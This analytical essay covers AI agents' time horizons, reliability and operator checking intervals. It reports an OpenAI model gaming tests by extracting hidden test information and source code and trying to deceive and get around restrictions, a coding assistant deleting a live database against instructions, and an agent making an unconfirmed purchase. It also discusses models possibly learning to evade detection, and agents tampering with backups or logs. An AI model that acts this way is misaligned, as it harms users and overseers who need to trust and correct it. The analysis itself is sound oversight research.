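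The November definition is more useful to someone who wants to run an agent unsupervised. If agents succeeded at 60 percent of tasks but needed help on more than half of those, they would have completed fewer than 30 percent unattended. The definition may slightly undercount the tasks agents can complete alone, because researchers sometimes help an agent that would have succeeded anyway.

OpenAI warns, according to iXBT, that changes in what staff delegate could account for part of the rise since March. If 20 percent of agents' tasks were monitoring training runs and 80 percent were writing code to serve models, agents would succeed 36 percent of the time at the rates in the table. With an even split, they would succeed 52 percent of the time without having improved at either kind of task.

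OpenAI's September data show some movement of this kind. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers also gave agents more high-level tasks and longer ones, which could have lowered the success rate if those tasks were unusually hard for their length, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

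### From success rates to horizons

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough horizons. The geometric midpoints of the two bands are about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes. In October, the odds of failure were 54 to 46, or 1.17, at the first length and 65 to 35, or 1.86, at the second. Doubling a task's length therefore multiplied the odds of failure by 1.58, so 2^β = 1.58 and the slope β is 0.66. The same steps for March give a slope of 1.

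| Month | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. The 50 percent horizon's doubling time was about five months, somewhat longer than the 3.6 months reported for METR's latest tasks.

The 80 percent figures are much less certain, because they lie far below the shortest task in either band. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been two percentage points higher or lower, the 80 percent horizon would have been anywhere from 10 to 24 minutes, while the 50 percent horizon would have stayed between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes. The same change to the March rate would put the 80 percent horizon between 6 and 22 minutes, so these two pairs of rates can't show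 whether that horizon grew.

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, also arrives at an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI. The figures match partly by luck, because Naam's includes an upward adjustment and the calculation above does not. For Google, Naam gives about nine minutes. Google published a chart very similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

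Naam finds that these horizons are 33 times shorter for OpenAI and 41 times shorter for Google than the ones current models would be expected to have on METR's tasks. They are more than 100 times shorter than those in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Naam concludes that the charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

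The two companies published success rates on their own work, and Naam made the comparison with METR. METR did not measure the larger number in that comparison, the expected horizon. Naam estimated it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the index. Multiplying out Naam's ratios gives an expected horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. An error of five points in the index would double or halve the gap.

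METR measured an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in May. That is 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. These ratios don't depend on an extrapolation, but they probably understate the gap for current models, because Mythos Preview is older than the models in use at OpenAI in October.

### Whose hours?

An hour-long task at OpenAI may not be equivalent to an hour-long task in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to each task. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as the AI companies' own staff, would be faster, and Naam cites estimates that an expert can be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI describes its task lengths as the time "a human would take", which could mean someone new to the project or the researcher who wrote the code.

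If it means the researcher, OpenAI's task lengths need converting before comparison with METR's. A task that takes a researcher 16 minutes would take METR's testers 2 hours 40 minutes if the researcher works ten times as fast. The table shows how the conversion would change the gap. The middle column compares the reported 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks with OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, and the last column uses Naam's ratio.

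| OpenAI staff's speed compared with METR's testers | Gap at 50 percent | Gap at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Equally fast | 18 times | 33 times |
| Three times as fast | 6 times | 11 times |
| Ten times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

Naam is right that even a tenfold difference in speed would not close the gap at 80 percent. But it would shrink the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, which is a far weaker objection to METR's chart and not much larger than the uncertainty in the horizons. The ratio of speeds is unknown and probably differs from task to task. It should be largest for repairs to code the researcher knows well and smallest for work that is new to everyone.

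Random errors in OpenAI's estimates of task length could also exaggerate the gap at 80 percent, because such errors flatten the success curve, as they do in METR's data.

Researchers also give agents tasks that are ambiguous or impossible, and the agents' tools sometimes break. Naam raises OpenAI's success rates to allow for this. If one task in ten was impossible, an agent that succeeded at 72 percent of all tasks would have succeeded at 80 percent of the possible ones. On the October curve, this adjustment would lengthen the 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to 32.

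This adjustment is appropriate for comparing OpenAI's agents with METR's results, since METR tries to remove broken tasks and spurious failures from its tests. But it is not appropriate when deciding how long to leave an agent alone, because an unclear instruction or a broken tool spoils the work even when the agent is not at fault.

OpenAI's method may instead overstate the agents' success rate. The September edition left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably harder than average. If the November edition did the same, the agents' success rate on all the tasks researchers gave them would be lower than the published rate.

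### What METR's tasks leave out

METR has long warned that its tasks are tidier than real ones. Most are what it calls low-context, meaning an agent can do them without knowing the history of a large codebase. Real jobs also tend to be less clearly defined. Lee points out that in a workplace the goal may change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

Witkin also quotes the paper by Kwa and colleagues on other ways its tasks differ from real work. Automatic scoring restricts the form of the answers, so the tasks require less judgement. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise a mistake. An agent can therefore fail and retry with little loss on these tasks, but in a shared system the failed attempt may already have broken a colleague's work.

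Automatic scoring also affects how well models are prepared for a test. AI companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Any task that a program can score can be used for this training. METR explains that it is difficult to build a benchmark that avoids any overestimate of real performance, because it would need more realistic scored tasks than the companies have built.

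In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR expected every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same field. It did not know by how much, or whether horizons on real work were shorter by a constant factor or also grew more slowly. OpenAI's figures, some of the first evidence on this, suggest a large gap, though differences in human speed could account for much of it. The evidence on growth is mixed. The 50 percent horizon rose fairly fast, but the 80 percent horizon is too uncertain to compare.

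The exponential growth that METR reported in November 2026 was also measured on tasks with checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about work whose quality only an expert can judge.

### Work that passes the tests

Scoring programs usually check whether code produces the right results. The people who maintain the code also care whether they can understand it, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether its own tests are thorough, so they may reject work that a scoring program would accept.

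METR (2025) used more realistic tests, drawing 18 issues from two large open-source projects, one with 8 million lines of code and the other with 100,000. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The sample was still selective, because METR included only issues for which the original contributor had written unit tests (short programs that check one piece of code).

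Human review shortens the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent one. Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours on automatically scored tasks and a slope of 0.66, and reviewers reject the same share of the work that passes the tests at every task length.

| Share of passing work that reviewers reject | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 h | 1 h 28 min |
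| 10% | 8 h 33 min | 31 min |
| 20% | 5 h 32 min | none |

If reviewers reject a fifth of the passing work, the agent can't reach 80 percent success at any task length, so it has no 80 percent horizon. This may be one reason the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work is wider at 80 percent than at 50 percent. According to TechRadar's report on OpenAI's study, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

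The problem is worse in open-ended research, where no program can check whether an answer is good. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down the questions their papers answered. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access, to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

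The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of looking for a better approach. Both runs ended with hours to spare and more than half the model budget unspent.

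Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the agents' logs support the reviewers' verdict. More unsupervised time would probably not have helped these agents, because they did not use the time they had. Someone checking in on the second day could have questioned the decision to drop the better ideas.

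### Other fields

An agent that does well at programming may have a far shorter horizon on other kinds of work. METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using models released up to early 2025. Most of these benchmarks had only an overall score available publicly, so METR assumed that success fell as steeply with task length as on its own tasks. It used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software.

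| Field | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer visually | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |

Poor control of the mouse may explain much of the gap in computer use. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, attributed 75 percent of failed examples to inaccurate clicks. An agent with that weakness could plan a two-hour job correctly and still fail at the first small button. Better tools might lengthen its horizon considerably even if its reasoning did not improve. METR had only limited data on computer use, and all the values are now old, but they show that a programming horizon can badly mislead someone who wants an agent to fill in web forms. METR also estimated that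 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

In some fields a horizon is not meaningful, because longer tasks are barely harder. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The length of a video also has little effect on how well models answer questions about it. METR left out results for which doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At that cutoff, the 50 percent horizon would be about 47 times the 80 percent horizon, and neither would be much help in predicting whether a model could do a particular task. The figure from OpenAI's October results is 1.58, which is above the cutoff, so task length is of some use in predicting success there.

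But at OpenAI the kind of work matters more. Success was 79 percent on monitoring a training run and 25 percent on writing code to serve models. On the October curve, that drop would correspond to making a task about 39 times longer, though this is only an illustration, because the two kinds of task may also differ in length. An operator who assumed the same horizon for both would check the monitoring far too often or the coding far too rarely.

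### Measuring a horizon on one's own work

An operator can avoid most of these problems by measuring the agent's success on the jobs it will actually do. Before each job, someone records the type of work and how long it would take the person who would otherwise do it. Estimates made afterwards are less trustworthy, because a job the agent failed at tends to look longer in hindsight. After the job, a reviewer records whether the result was good enough to use and whether anyone had to help.

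This record measures tasks by how many hours they take the operator's own staff, so the speed of METR's testers no longer matters. It should also include tasks with ambiguous instructions or faulty tools, since the agent will encounter these again. The operator should assign the agent some jobs at random, because if staff delegate only what they expect it to do well, its success rate will not apply to the rest of their work.

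A few dozen jobs can be enough to detect large differences in success rate. If an agent succeeds at 16 of 20 monitoring jobs and 5 of 20 programming jobs, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 58 to 92 percent and 11 to 47 percent, which do not overlap. Locating an 80 percent horizon takes far more jobs. With 40 successes in 50 jobs of similar length, the interval still runs from about 67 to 89 percent. On a curve as shallow as OpenAI's in October, tasks with a 67 percent success rate are about eight times as long as tasks with an 89 percent rate.

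## A failed task and a harmful act are different things

An operator who records an agent's results on real jobs will learn how often it fails, but not how bad the failures are. METR's horizons also leave out severity, because METR reduces every run to a success or a failure before it fits the curve. An agent scores zero whether it returns a wrong number or deletes the database it was supposed to search. Even a well-measured 99 percent horizon would mean only that one task in 100 fails, and that failure could be of either kind.

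A success can also hide harm. The table shows the four possible combinations for an agent that manages files.

| Outcome | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success, harmless | The agent sorts a shared folder as asked | 1 |
| Success, harmful | It frees the disk space it was asked to free by deleting the only copy of a colleague's work | 1 |
| Failure, harmless | It puts some files in the wrong folder, and someone moves them in a few seconds | 0 |
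| Failure, harmful | It permanently deletes documents that it should have moved | 0 |

Harmful acts of this kind have happened outside tests. Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

METR's tasks give an agent little opportunity to do lasting damage, because few of them penalise a mistake. Kwa and colleagues avoided tasks that do, partly to keep down the cost of timing humans. They also rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, two of which concern mistakes that are hard to undo. One is whether a fairly weak human tester would have more than a 20 percent chance of making an early mistake that permanently lowered the score they could reach. The other is whether an agent could easily return the task to its starting state, leaving aside obviously bad actions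 such as deleting the whole working environment.

Both features are about damage to the agent's own score. A test environment normally contains nothing anyone will need afterwards, so an agent that wrecks it has only failed the task.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, it had to decide how to score runs that used forbidden methods. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to obtain information about hidden tests in one task, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

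The model's 50 percent horizon on the TH1.1 suite depended mostly on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that much growth takes more than 16 months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the gap to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

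METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its best competitors, which is a reason to doubt the 270-hour figure.

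If cheating counts as success, the horizon measures how long a task can be before the scoring program stops accepting the agent's work, so an agent that cheats more successfully gets a longer horizon. Someone who treats the horizon as a measure of trust might then leave GPT-5.6 Sol alone with nearly seven working weeks' worth of work, even though the figure is that high only because the model broke the rules.

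METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so an agent that breaks the rules gets the same score as one that honestly gets stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer, although METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who compared only their horizons would see no reason to supervise one more closely than the other. The 11.3-hour figure may also understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, since it might have been able to complete some tasks properly if it hadn't cheated on them.

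Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated is reasonable only if the tasks in those runs are otherwise like the rest. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out removes tasks it would have failed and overestimates the horizon.

The share of runs in which an agent broke the rules would be useful to operators alongside the time horizon. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in an operator's own work could be higher or lower.

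A low rate could also mean that the model hides its cheating better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it. If future models showed far less of this behaviour, METR says it could become more concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. (METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

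GPT-5.6 Sol used forbidden methods in METR's tests. OpenAI also monitored the model's use inside the company, and the incidents it shared with METR included attempts by the model to deceive and to get around restrictions.

### Measuring how serious failures are

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power set different limits for different kinds of failure, with the strictest limits for the worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton University study in which agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, applies this approach to AI agents and divides reliability into four dimensions.

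| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether an agent behaves the same way each time | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with faults and small changes | Reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated tool failures |
| Predictability | Whether it can tell when it is likely to fail | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
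| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious this is | A language model read the record of each run |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions for a general assistant that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had already found errors in the remaining 24.

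Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they became no better at identifying which answers were wrong. This is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone, because it will not recognize when to stop and ask. Large models were often no more consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

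The overall reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still have a high average. Safety is treated as a separate constraint, so good results elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it.

The safety score is 1 minus a penalty, which is the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule multiplied by the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts.

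This method can detect problems in tasks that the agent completes. τ-bench itself counts a task as a success if the final database matches the correct one, so an agent can change a booking without checking the caller's identity and still pass. The researchers cite this as a violation even when the caller is the customer, because someone who guessed a booking reference could exploit the same gap.

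The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. These results are encouraging about routine mistakes, but the method is less suited to rare and severe ones.

The severity scale is very compressed, because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one (1 versus 0.25). An agent that commits one low-severity violation in every 25 tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent that commits one high-severity violation in every 100. If the first agent occasionally gets a small refund wrong and the second occasionally destroys a customer database, few companies would consider them equally safe. The researchers also publish the number of violations at each level of severity, which is more informative than the score.

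The test is also too small to rule out rare disasters. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If an agent committed no severe violations in any of them, its true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, even if the runs were independent. Aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No one can confirm a rate that low by watching an agent do a few hundred tasks, so an operator has to limit the damage a failure can do.

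### Low stakes and reversible damage

A success rate is a good enough guide when no single failure matters much. In *Low stakes alignment*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can correct it before it does anything irreversibly bad.

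Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ (rho) be the most that any one decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can train it on the results. The total damage possible before retraining is then ρ × k. Over T decisions, the goal is to do worse than a well-behaved system by no more than a fixed multiple of

ρ × k × √T

√T grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working. But this guarantee is of little use if ρ × k is already comparable to everything at stake.

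The same reasoning applies to an agent if checkpoints take the place of retraining. Then k is the number of decisions the agent makes between checkpoints, and ρ × k is the most damage it can do before a person looks at its work. The operator must be able to bear that much damage.

The damage must also be reversible, or so small that its permanence doesn't matter. Christiano measures the harm from a decision assuming the system behaves well from then on. A repairable mistake therefore counts only for the work of fixing it and any harm done in the meantime, while a permanent loss counts in full. An unsupervised span is acceptable only if the operator could bear and reverse the worst the agent might do before the next check.

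Suppose an agent edits a copy of a customer database and can make up to 200 changes between checks. If each change takes at most three minutes to undo, the worst case is ten hours of repairs, and halving the span between checks halves the worst case. Now suppose the agent works on the original, with no backup and with permission to delete it. One command could destroy everything, so ρ is the value of the whole database, and even checking every minute would not make this safe. The operator has to reduce ρ by making a backup, withdrawing the permission or requiring a person to approve each deletion.

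The limit on ρ has to hold in every situation the agent can create. Switching off the backups does no damage by itself, but it makes any later deletion permanent. The agent must therefore be unable to alter the backups, the log of its actions or the checkpoint. Christiano's definition similarly requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the process used to retrain them.

Whether damage can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices it. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can't restore a record that was corrupted 31 days before anyone noticed. Some acts can't be undone however soon they are discovered. For example, a company can't take back a confidential file once someone outside has read it.

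Low stakes do not make an agent safe if the person checking it cannot recognise the harm. Christiano warns that a situation can get worse through thousands of tiny changes, each too hard for people to understand. On a much smaller scale, an agent might overpay each of 1,000 refunds a month by $20. No single error is serious, but together they cost the company $20,000 a month until someone spots the pattern. Checks on individual refunds might all miss it if each amount looks plausible.

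An agent's time horizon doesn't determine how much damage it can do. Two agents with the same permissions, one with a horizon of 40 minutes and the other of 40 hours, could both delete the same database. The horizon becomes useful once the operator has limited the possible damage, because average success is then what matters. The operator can then decide how often to check the agent by weighing the losses from failed tasks against the effort of checking.

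### Whether competence prevents accidents

A long horizon may still be indirect evidence of safety, because a more capable agent should have fewer accidents. An agent that understands what a command does is less likely to delete the wrong folder. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, a simple mistake that better reasoning should prevent.

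Stronger models also recover better from their mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 to repeating actions that had already failed. For OpenAI's later o1 model, the figure was 2 of 32.

But competence mainly reduces the harm that comes from failing. Let p be the agent's success rate, a the share of failures that do harm, and b the share of successes that do harm. The chance that a task ends in harm is then

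(1 − p) × a + p × b

The table uses invented values, with harm in 5 percent of failures and 0.5 percent of successes.

| Success rate | Harm from failures | Harm from successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 2.75% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.55% |

Between the first row and the last, failures become 50 times rarer but harm only five times rarer. At a success rate of 99 percent, nearly all the remaining harm comes from tasks the agent completes. Raising the success rate further can't reduce the total rate of harm below 0.5 percent unless the agent also does less harm when it succeeds.

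It is unclear whether harmful acts become rarer as agents improve. The fall in violations on the airline tasks suggests that they might, but METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of its time, than by weaker ones. A single model can't establish a trend, and cheating on a test isn't the same as harming a customer. Still, the model's skill clearly didn't stop it from using forbidden methods, and probably helped it find them.

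Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability must be measured separately from capability, because a capable agent is certain to be reliable only if its accuracy is perfect. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. Even perfect accuracy would not rule out severe harm if the scoring program checked only the final result, because an agent could reach that result by harmful means every time.

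Operators can also cancel out the benefit of a more competent agent by giving it more to do. A weak agent might draft refunds for an employee to approve, while a strong one has access to the payment system and issues them itself. The strong agent may make far fewer mistakes, but each one takes effect immediately. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If an operator grants wider permissions because an agent's horizon has grown, the worst possible damage can rise even as accidents become rarer.

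## Working out how far apart checks should be

Once an operator has limited the damage an agent can do, how often to check it depends mainly on how much of a person's time each check takes and how much work is wasted when a mistake goes unnoticed. People who run supercomputers face a similar trade-off when they decide how often a long computation should save its progress. Their solution also gives an interval for checking agents, which an operator can compare with the 50, 80 and 99 percent horizons.

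### The Young and Daly rule

A large computation can use so many processors at once that one of them fails every few hours. The program therefore saves its state from time to time, so that a failure destroys only the work done since the last save. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, work out the best interval from two kinds of waste. If the program saves after every W minutes of work and a save takes C minutes, saving costs about C/W minutes per minute of work. If failures come every μ (mu) minutes on average, and strike halfway through an interval on average, repeating lost work costs about W/(2μ). The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

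W = √(2 × C × μ)

If a failure occurs every eight hours and each save takes 20 minutes, the Young and Daly rule gives an interval of about 2 hours 20 minutes between saves.

The interval doesn't have to be exact, because one twice or half as long as the best raises the combined waste by only a quarter. In Bautista-Gomez and colleagues' version of this example, the program can save only once every 20 minutes, so it may miss the ideal moment, but it still reaches 99 percent of the best possible efficiency.

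A crashed processor is obvious at once, but an agent's mistake often isn't. It is more like what engineers call a silent error, which corrupts a result without stopping the program. If the program looks for silent errors only just before each save, an error anywhere in the interval costs the whole interval, not half of it. The cost of lost work doubles to W/μ and the 2 drops out of the formula:

W = √(c × μ) = √(c/λ)

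Here c is the cost of a check, including the save, and λ (lambda) is the hazard rate, or 1/μ.

Engineers developed both formulas for hardware. The rest of this section applies them to agents as an illustration, not a tested method. This assumes that every check finds and repairs all mistakes, and that losing a minute of work is as bad as spending a minute on checking. It also assumes that the hazard per human minute is constant, and that a short task is like the opening stretch of a longer one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains that METR's data can't confirm either of the last two assumptions.

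### Two intervals for one agent

METR (2026) put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. Suppose checking an agent like this takes ten minutes.

If the hazard λ is constant, a 50 percent chance of completing 720 minutes of work means λ is 0.693/720, or 0.00096 per minute. The best interval is then √(10/0.00096), or about 102 minutes of human task time. The agent has a 91 percent chance of completing that much work without a mistake.

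The prediction of 91 percent success at 102 minutes is too high, because the agent's measured success rate has already fallen to 80 percent at 70 minutes. METR's fitted curve gives about 76 percent at 102 minutes. An operator who relied on the prediction would expect one span in 11 to fail, but almost one in four would.

The 80 percent horizon gives a hazard of 0.223/70, or 0.0032 per minute, more than three times as high. The best interval falls to √(10/0.0032), or about 56 minutes. The model now predicts 84 percent success over each span, close to the 82 percent on METR's curve. For every hour of work the agent does, the operator spends about 11 minutes on checks and loses about 11 minutes of work. (A more exact calculation, which allows for the agent failing again when it repeats a span, gives 51 minutes.)

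The operator should estimate the hazard rate from the agent's success rate on tasks about as long as the intended interval between checks. If the calculated interval is far from the length of those tasks, the operator should estimate the hazard rate again from tasks about as long as the new interval.

Choosing between 56 and 102 minutes affects the combined cost less than it affects how often the operator expects failures. With the higher hazard, checking every 102 minutes instead of every 56 raises the combined cost by 18 percent. If failures instead follow METR's fitted curve, on which they rise more slowly than task length, the combined cost is slightly lower at 102 minutes than at 56, and it stays within about 10 percent of its minimum for any interval from 50 minutes to over three hours. This holds only if a failure does no harm beyond the wasted work. Otherwise, an operator who planned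 for failures in one interval out of 11 could face much more damage than expected if the rate is one in four.

Only the fixed part of a check's length should count towards c, such as the time it takes the person checking to stop their own work and remember what the agent was doing. Reading the work takes longer after a long span, but the total reading for the job is the same however the operator divides it up, so it doesn't affect the best interval. If four of the ten minutes are fixed and six are reading, the best interval for this agent is about 35 minutes instead of 56.

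### Damage that grows until someone notices

An agent that sends out wrong invoices does more harm the longer it continues. Let d be the damage done in each minute that a mistake goes unnoticed, as a multiple of the value of a minute's work. A mistake goes unnoticed for half a span on average, so the cost per minute of work becomes

c/W + λW × (1 + d/2)

and the best interval is

W = √(c / (λ × (1 + d/2)))

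If d is 98, the bracket is 50 and the interval shrinks by a factor of about seven, from 56 minutes to eight. Damage has to grow quite fast to have this effect, because the interval shrinks only with the square root of the bracket. If d is 6, so that each minute of delay does harm equal to the value of six minutes of work, the interval is still 28 minutes.

The eight-minute figure is better read as a warning that regular checks are impractical here than as a schedule. Each check takes ten minutes, whereas Bautista-Gomez and colleagues derive their formulas for intervals about ten times longer than a check. Checks and lost work would take about 2.5 minutes for every minute of work the agent did, so someone who could do the work themselves would be better off doing so.

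At the best interval, the checks use up as much value as the mistakes do, so if that interval is less than twice the length of a check, the combined loss is greater than the value of the work. For this agent and a ten-minute check, that happens when d exceeds about 14. The operator then has to make the checks quicker or the mistakes less harmful, for instance by holding the invoices in a queue until someone has looked at them.

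The hazard calculated from the 80 percent horizon may also be too low for eight-minute spans. It implies that the agent succeeds at 97 or 98 percent of them. METR's standard curve gives 94 percent, and its version with one slope for all models gives 97. If 94 percent is right, the agent fails more than twice as often as the calculation assumed.

Damage can also continue while the person is checking. A fixed delay like this adds to the damage from every mistake but doesn't change the best interval between checks. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proved a similar result for computer programs that save their progress. When errors and detection delays both follow exponential distributions, the average delay has no effect on the best interval between saves, because each error incurs the delay once, however often the program saves.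 This contradicted an earlier paper's conclusion that programs should save less often if errors take longer to detect.

The delay can still cause large losses. If d is 98 and the invoices keep going out during each ten-minute check, the extra damage equals about three minutes of work for every minute the agent works, which is more than the checks and all the other losses combined. Stopping the invoices before starting to read would help this operator more than any change in the interval.

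### Damage that no spacing reduces

Some acts, such as deleting the only copy of a file, do all their harm at once. Suppose that in each minute of work an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying something worth 500,000 minutes of work, or about four years of one person's time. The expected loss is half a minute per minute of work, whether the operator checks every five minutes or every five hours, because it doesn't depend on W. This exceeds the total time taken up by checks and lost work at the 56-minute interval, even though the agent would destroy something in fewer than one in 1,000 twelve-hour jobs.

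A periodic check could prevent such an act only if it happened to fall between the agent's decision and the act. Requiring approval puts a check there every time. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) includes this step in a general design for agents, in which a person reviews consequential or irreversible actions before they take effect and blocked actions go back to the agent for revision.

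Approval can take little time if the agent rarely needs it. If this agent has to delete something once in every ten hours of work, and each approval takes five minutes, the operator spends half a minute per hour of work to avoid an expected loss of 30 minutes. Even if the operator wrongly approves one harmful deletion in 20, the remaining loss is only a minute and a half per hour. If the agent never needs to delete anything, the operator can withdraw the permission, which requires no approval time and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

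### Checking at the 50, 80 or 99 percent horizon

An operator might prefer a simpler rule, such as checking whenever the agent has done as much work as its 80 percent horizon. The formula shows when that would be right. If p is the success rate at the chosen horizon, checking there is best when

c = W × (−ln p) × (1 + d/2)

The table applies this to the same agent, with two minutes as a rough guess for its 99 percent horizon.

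| Check at the | Interval | Best if a check costs (mistakes only waste work) | Best if a check costs (d = 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 12 h | 8 h 19 min | 416 h |
| 80 percent horizon | 70 min | 16 min | 13 h |
| 99 percent horizon | about 2 min | about 1 second | about 1 min |

The 80 percent horizon is a reasonable interval between checks for ordinary work that a person can check in 10 to 20 minutes and where errors do no harm before they are caught. This is partly a coincidence, because the rule works when a check takes about 22 percent as long as the interval, and a ten-minute check is near that for an agent with a 70-minute horizon. An agent's best interval grows only with the square root of its horizon. For an agent with an 80 percent horizon of seven hours, the best interval with the same ten-minute check is about 2 hours 20 minutes, so checking every seven hours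 would be only a third as often as it should be.

The 50 percent horizon of 12 hours is much harder to defend as the interval between checks. It is the best interval only if checking 12 hours of work takes more than eight hours, and by then the checks and lost work outweigh the value of the work. The exception is when losing failed work matters very little. With a ten-minute check, 12 hours is the best interval if losing a minute of human task time matters only as much as spending a fiftieth of a minute of the checker's time. That could be true of optional jobs that an agent attempts overnight on a copy of the data, where a person looks at the results in the morning and discards the failures.

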